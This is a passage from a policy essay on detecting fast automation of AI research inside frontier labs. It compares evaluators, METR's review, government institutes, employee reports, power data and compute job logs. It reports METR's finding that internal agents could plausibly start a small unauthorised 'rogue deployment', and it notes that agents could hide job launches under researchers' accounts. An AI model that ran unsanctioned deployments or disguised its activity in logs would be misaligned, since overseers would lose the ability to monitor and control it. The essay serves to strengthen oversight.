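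The same inquiry shows why continuous access is better than visits. The investigators planned to spend two days at OpenAI but made three visits totalling six days. They received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after they had pointed out gaps in the data. They also had so much to read that they relied heavily on AI agents, whose analysis was often wrong or missing important details, according to Ryan Greenblatt, an investigator quoted by Mother Jones. Someone who already worked there would have known what a complete set of records looked like, but would still have had too much to read.

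More than 200 researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, signed a public letter in September asking for evaluators to have independent control of their findings, broad access and protection from retaliation. Evaluators also need good security, because a thief could get in through any outsider who has access. METR disclosed that attackers stole one of its keys to public models earlier in 2026 and later probed its public systems, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive.

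### METR's review of four companies

The broadest outside review so far is METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models and to the reasoning those models write before they answer. Each also shared private information about how it used and monitored AI internally and how quickly its models were improving. METR wrote a confidential report for each company, asked which private facts it could disclose, and then wrote a public report that did not need the companies' approval.

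METR wanted to know whether AI agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running on their own without anyone's knowledge or permission. It concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small one, but could not have made it very hard to remove. It expected that to change substantially within months.

The review looked at whole companies and did not wait for a product launch, both of which a check on internal research needs. METR is unusually frank about the review's weaknesses. Any participant could have dropped out silently before approving the use of its private information. This is a serious flaw because the company with the most to hide has the strongest reason to leave, and readers would never learn that it had taken part. METR mentioned redactions only when it considered them highly relevant to its conclusions.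 It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies.

The review was also slow. It covered the four weeks to 16 March and came out on 19 May, 64 days later. If METR repeated the review every six months, a company that automated its research just after one review period ended could go about eight months before the next review came out. Periodic reviews are useful for catching a gradual trend or a weak safeguard, but they cannot give prompt warning of a sudden change. The statutory audits that Illinois will require from 2028 will be even less frequent, at one a year.

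### Government institutes

A government institute has easier access than a non-profit to officials with the power to act. Its staff can also hold security clearances and compare what a company discloses with secret intelligence about hackers or foreign laboratories. If it already has access to a model, a team like Britain's AI Security Institute can find a dangerous new ability within days or weeks.

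However, testing a model is a poor way to find out how much of a company's research is automated. A model might be able to run experiments for a week without help while the company still requires people to approve each one. Another company might hand most of its research to a weaker model. To distinguish these cases, the institute would need the companies' records as well as their models. Its voluntary agreements were designed around testing models before release, and it may never see a model that a company doesn't plan to sell.

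Voluntary access can also disappear for reasons unrelated to the company. In 2026 the US government asked American companies to withhold models from the British institute, and it did not reverse that request until October. In September Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1, which left the institute without access to one of the strongest models in the world. Anthropic may have done so more because of the government's request than to avoid scrutiny.

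The British government could pass a law giving the institute a right to inspect, but it would be hard to enforce against a laboratory in San Francisco. The US government could enforce such a law much more easily, because the most advanced developers, their staff and many of their chips are within its jurisdiction. Access for an American body is therefore the most valuable, but other countries can rely on it least. An agreement that let several institutes share urgent findings would help, provided no single government could end it for the others.

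Courts can force a company to hand over information it refused to volunteer. In November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI and alleged that the Hugging Face intrusion was one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The allegation is unproven, but if the case goes ahead, lawyers may obtain internal messages that no embedded assessor can read. Lawsuits are a good way to punish concealment, but they usually start after something has gone wrong and can take years, so they are a poor way to discover a speed-up.

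### Employees who raise concerns

An engineer who sees agents take over the last human tasks can tell someone the same day. Employees also know things that are never written down, such as whether the people who approve experiments read what they are approving. Even if a company limited how many people knew about its programme to keep it secret, some employees would still have to know.

California's SB 53 bars frontier developers from retaliating against employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents when they report certain dangers to the attorney general, a federal authority or a suitable person inside the company. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger resulting from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken the act. Large developers must also run an anonymous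 internal channel for such reports.

That protection is poorly suited to automated research. Full automation isn't itself a catastrophic risk under the act or a violation of it, so an engineer who reported only that agents now did all the research might not qualify. The engineer would have a stronger case if the company had promised human approval in its published framework and then dropped it. Many engineers' jobs don't involve managing incident risk, so they would have to rely on California's general law for people who report illegal conduct. The list of people to whom a protected employee can report also leaves out outside evaluators and journalists. Federal securities rules give investors some protection, because a company may not stop its staff from telling the Securities and Exchange Commission about a possible violation, such as a false statement about who directs its research.

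The gap over evaluators became important at OpenAI a few weeks before it announced its assessors. CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that the company dismissed three employees for, in its words, "violating our policies on accessing and handling sensitive company information". Two of them, the safety researchers Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe OpenAI dismissed them over how they had communicated with third-party evaluators. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that the company would search their personal phones. OpenAI disputed this account and said it remained committed to working with outside assessors.

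Outsiders can't settle this from the public evidence. Both sides could be describing the same events, if the researchers told an evaluator something they thought it needed to know and OpenAI regarded that as a leak. OpenAI was still finalising its contracts with assessors at the time, so staff may not have had an agreed way to share sensitive facts. Whoever was right, employees who have seen colleagues lose their jobs in a dispute about talking to evaluators will be more careful about doing so.

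OpenAI's terms for Apollo make this caution a bigger problem. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. Apollo may disclose that OpenAI declined to confirm something, which is a useful safeguard. The rule has a reasonable purpose, since employees can be mistaken or hold a grudge. But it also means that a tip can only start an investigation, and someone needs enough access to finish it. METR has proposed that companies allow private interviews with staff, which would help with both problems.

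Legislators could make employees a much better source of early warning by also letting them report safely to embedded evaluators and adding the start of full automation to the subjects they may report on. Neither change would help if nobody came forward. Staff can be silent because nothing has happened, because they don't realise that what happened is important, or because disclosure could lower the value of shares they want to sell.

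### Computing and power use

Without the company's permission, outsiders can use satellite images and a data centre's electricity use to estimate roughly how many chips it has. That estimate puts an upper limit on the training and experiments the company can do there. A company that reported half as many chips as its electricity use suggested would need to explain the difference.

Outsiders can learn very little about automation from a site's total power use, though. Suppose a site draws 1,000 megawatts, each chip can run ten agents at once, and each chip needs 1.5 kilowatts including its share of the cooling. The 30,000 agents on Anthropic's most-used internal platform would then use 3,000 chips and draw 4.5 megawatts, less than half of one per cent of the site's power. A million agents would draw 150 megawatts, but the company could run them on chips taken from experiments or customers,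 and the total would stay the same.

Anthropic's recent history supports this. METR believes that faster growth in training compute did not explain the company's acceleration. If so, an outsider who watched only its chips would have had no particular reason to think its rate of progress had doubled.

Hourly figures are slightly more informative. People use chatbots less at night, while research agents work around the clock, so a site whose night-time demand rose towards its daytime level might be running more research agents. It might also have started a long training run or gained customers in Asia. Customers also run their own agents overnight.

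Outsiders could check a company's report against records from its data centre, where scheduling software normally logs which account launched each job, how many chips it used and how long it ran. With those logs, an inspector could see within a day that agents had started launching most of the experiments. Companies won't publish the logs, which would reveal a lot about their research plans, but a program running on the company's premises could count the jobs and send out only the totals. A cloud provider that rents chips to a developer may have some of this information, though often it knows only how many chips the developer is using.

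A company could distort the count by letting agents launch jobs from a researcher's account. Leaving the jobs out of the logs would be harder, because the chips would draw more power than the recorded jobs would use. Power data is therefore more useful for checking the logs than on its own.

### Getting from months to days

The table compares the checks as they stood in December 2026, except for the last row, which assumes that a law or contract gives inspectors access to the records.

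| Check | Speed | Depth | Independence | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | Days to notice, weeks or months to publish | High within the agreed scope | Moderate; the company chooses them and can redact | Anthropic and OpenAI |
| METR's periodic review | Two to three months | Fairly high | Moderate; companies could leave silently | Four companies |
| Government institutes | Days or weeks with the model in hand | High on a model's abilities, low on how the company works | Free of company money, but dependent on consent | Companies that agree |
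| Employees | Hours, if someone speaks | High on what one person has seen | High, though fear can silence them | Potentially any company |
| Satellite images and power data | Days or weeks | Low | High | Most large sites |
| Records of computing jobs | About a day | High on who launches experiments | Depends on who runs the count | Companies covered by the law or contract |

No single method in the table provides both speed and depth without the company's goodwill. The most promising combination starts with the job records, because they can reveal a change before anyone decides to report it. An embedded evaluator would investigate any sudden shift and have a legal right to confidentially warn a named government office without asking the company. Employees could report to the same evaluator or office under legal protection. The public would get a short account after officials had dealt with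 anything dangerous.

Suppose the company that lets agents take over all of its research on 1 March 2027 had people approve every experiment until then. If the alarm goes off when agents have launched more than half of the past seven days' experiments without approval, it will go off at the end of 4 March. If the evaluator then spends two days looking at the logs and questioning staff, it can warn the government on 6 March. At ten times the ordinary speed, the company would have made less than two months of ordinary progress by then. Under existing law, the government might hear nothing until late May, when the company would have made almost two and a half years of ordinary progress.

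The alarm's timing depends heavily on the length of the counting period. With a 30-day period, the same alarm would not go off until the middle of March. With a one-day period, it would go off even sooner than it does now, but a holiday weekend could cause a false alarm. A few false alarms would be tolerable, since the first response is only a conversation with the evaluator.

This arrangement works best when automation arrives suddenly. If the agents' share rose by two percentage points a month, the alarm would go off long after people had stopped making the important decisions. Rubber-stamp approvals would also keep the count low. The evaluator or an employee would have to notice them, so the count can't replace either.

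Outside checks would not need many people. If six companies each had six evaluators, as many as METR has at Anthropic, the total would be 36. It would be harder to find that many people who understand frontier research, don't work for a competitor and can keep secrets than to pay them. METR already works at both Anthropic and OpenAI, and an organisation that checks several companies could leave them all without a proper check if it were weak or too anxious to keep its access.

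The government office also has to be ready to receive an evaluator's warning. The warning should go to a duty officer who knows what it means and whom to call, not to a public tip-off address like the one OpenAI used in the Medicare case.
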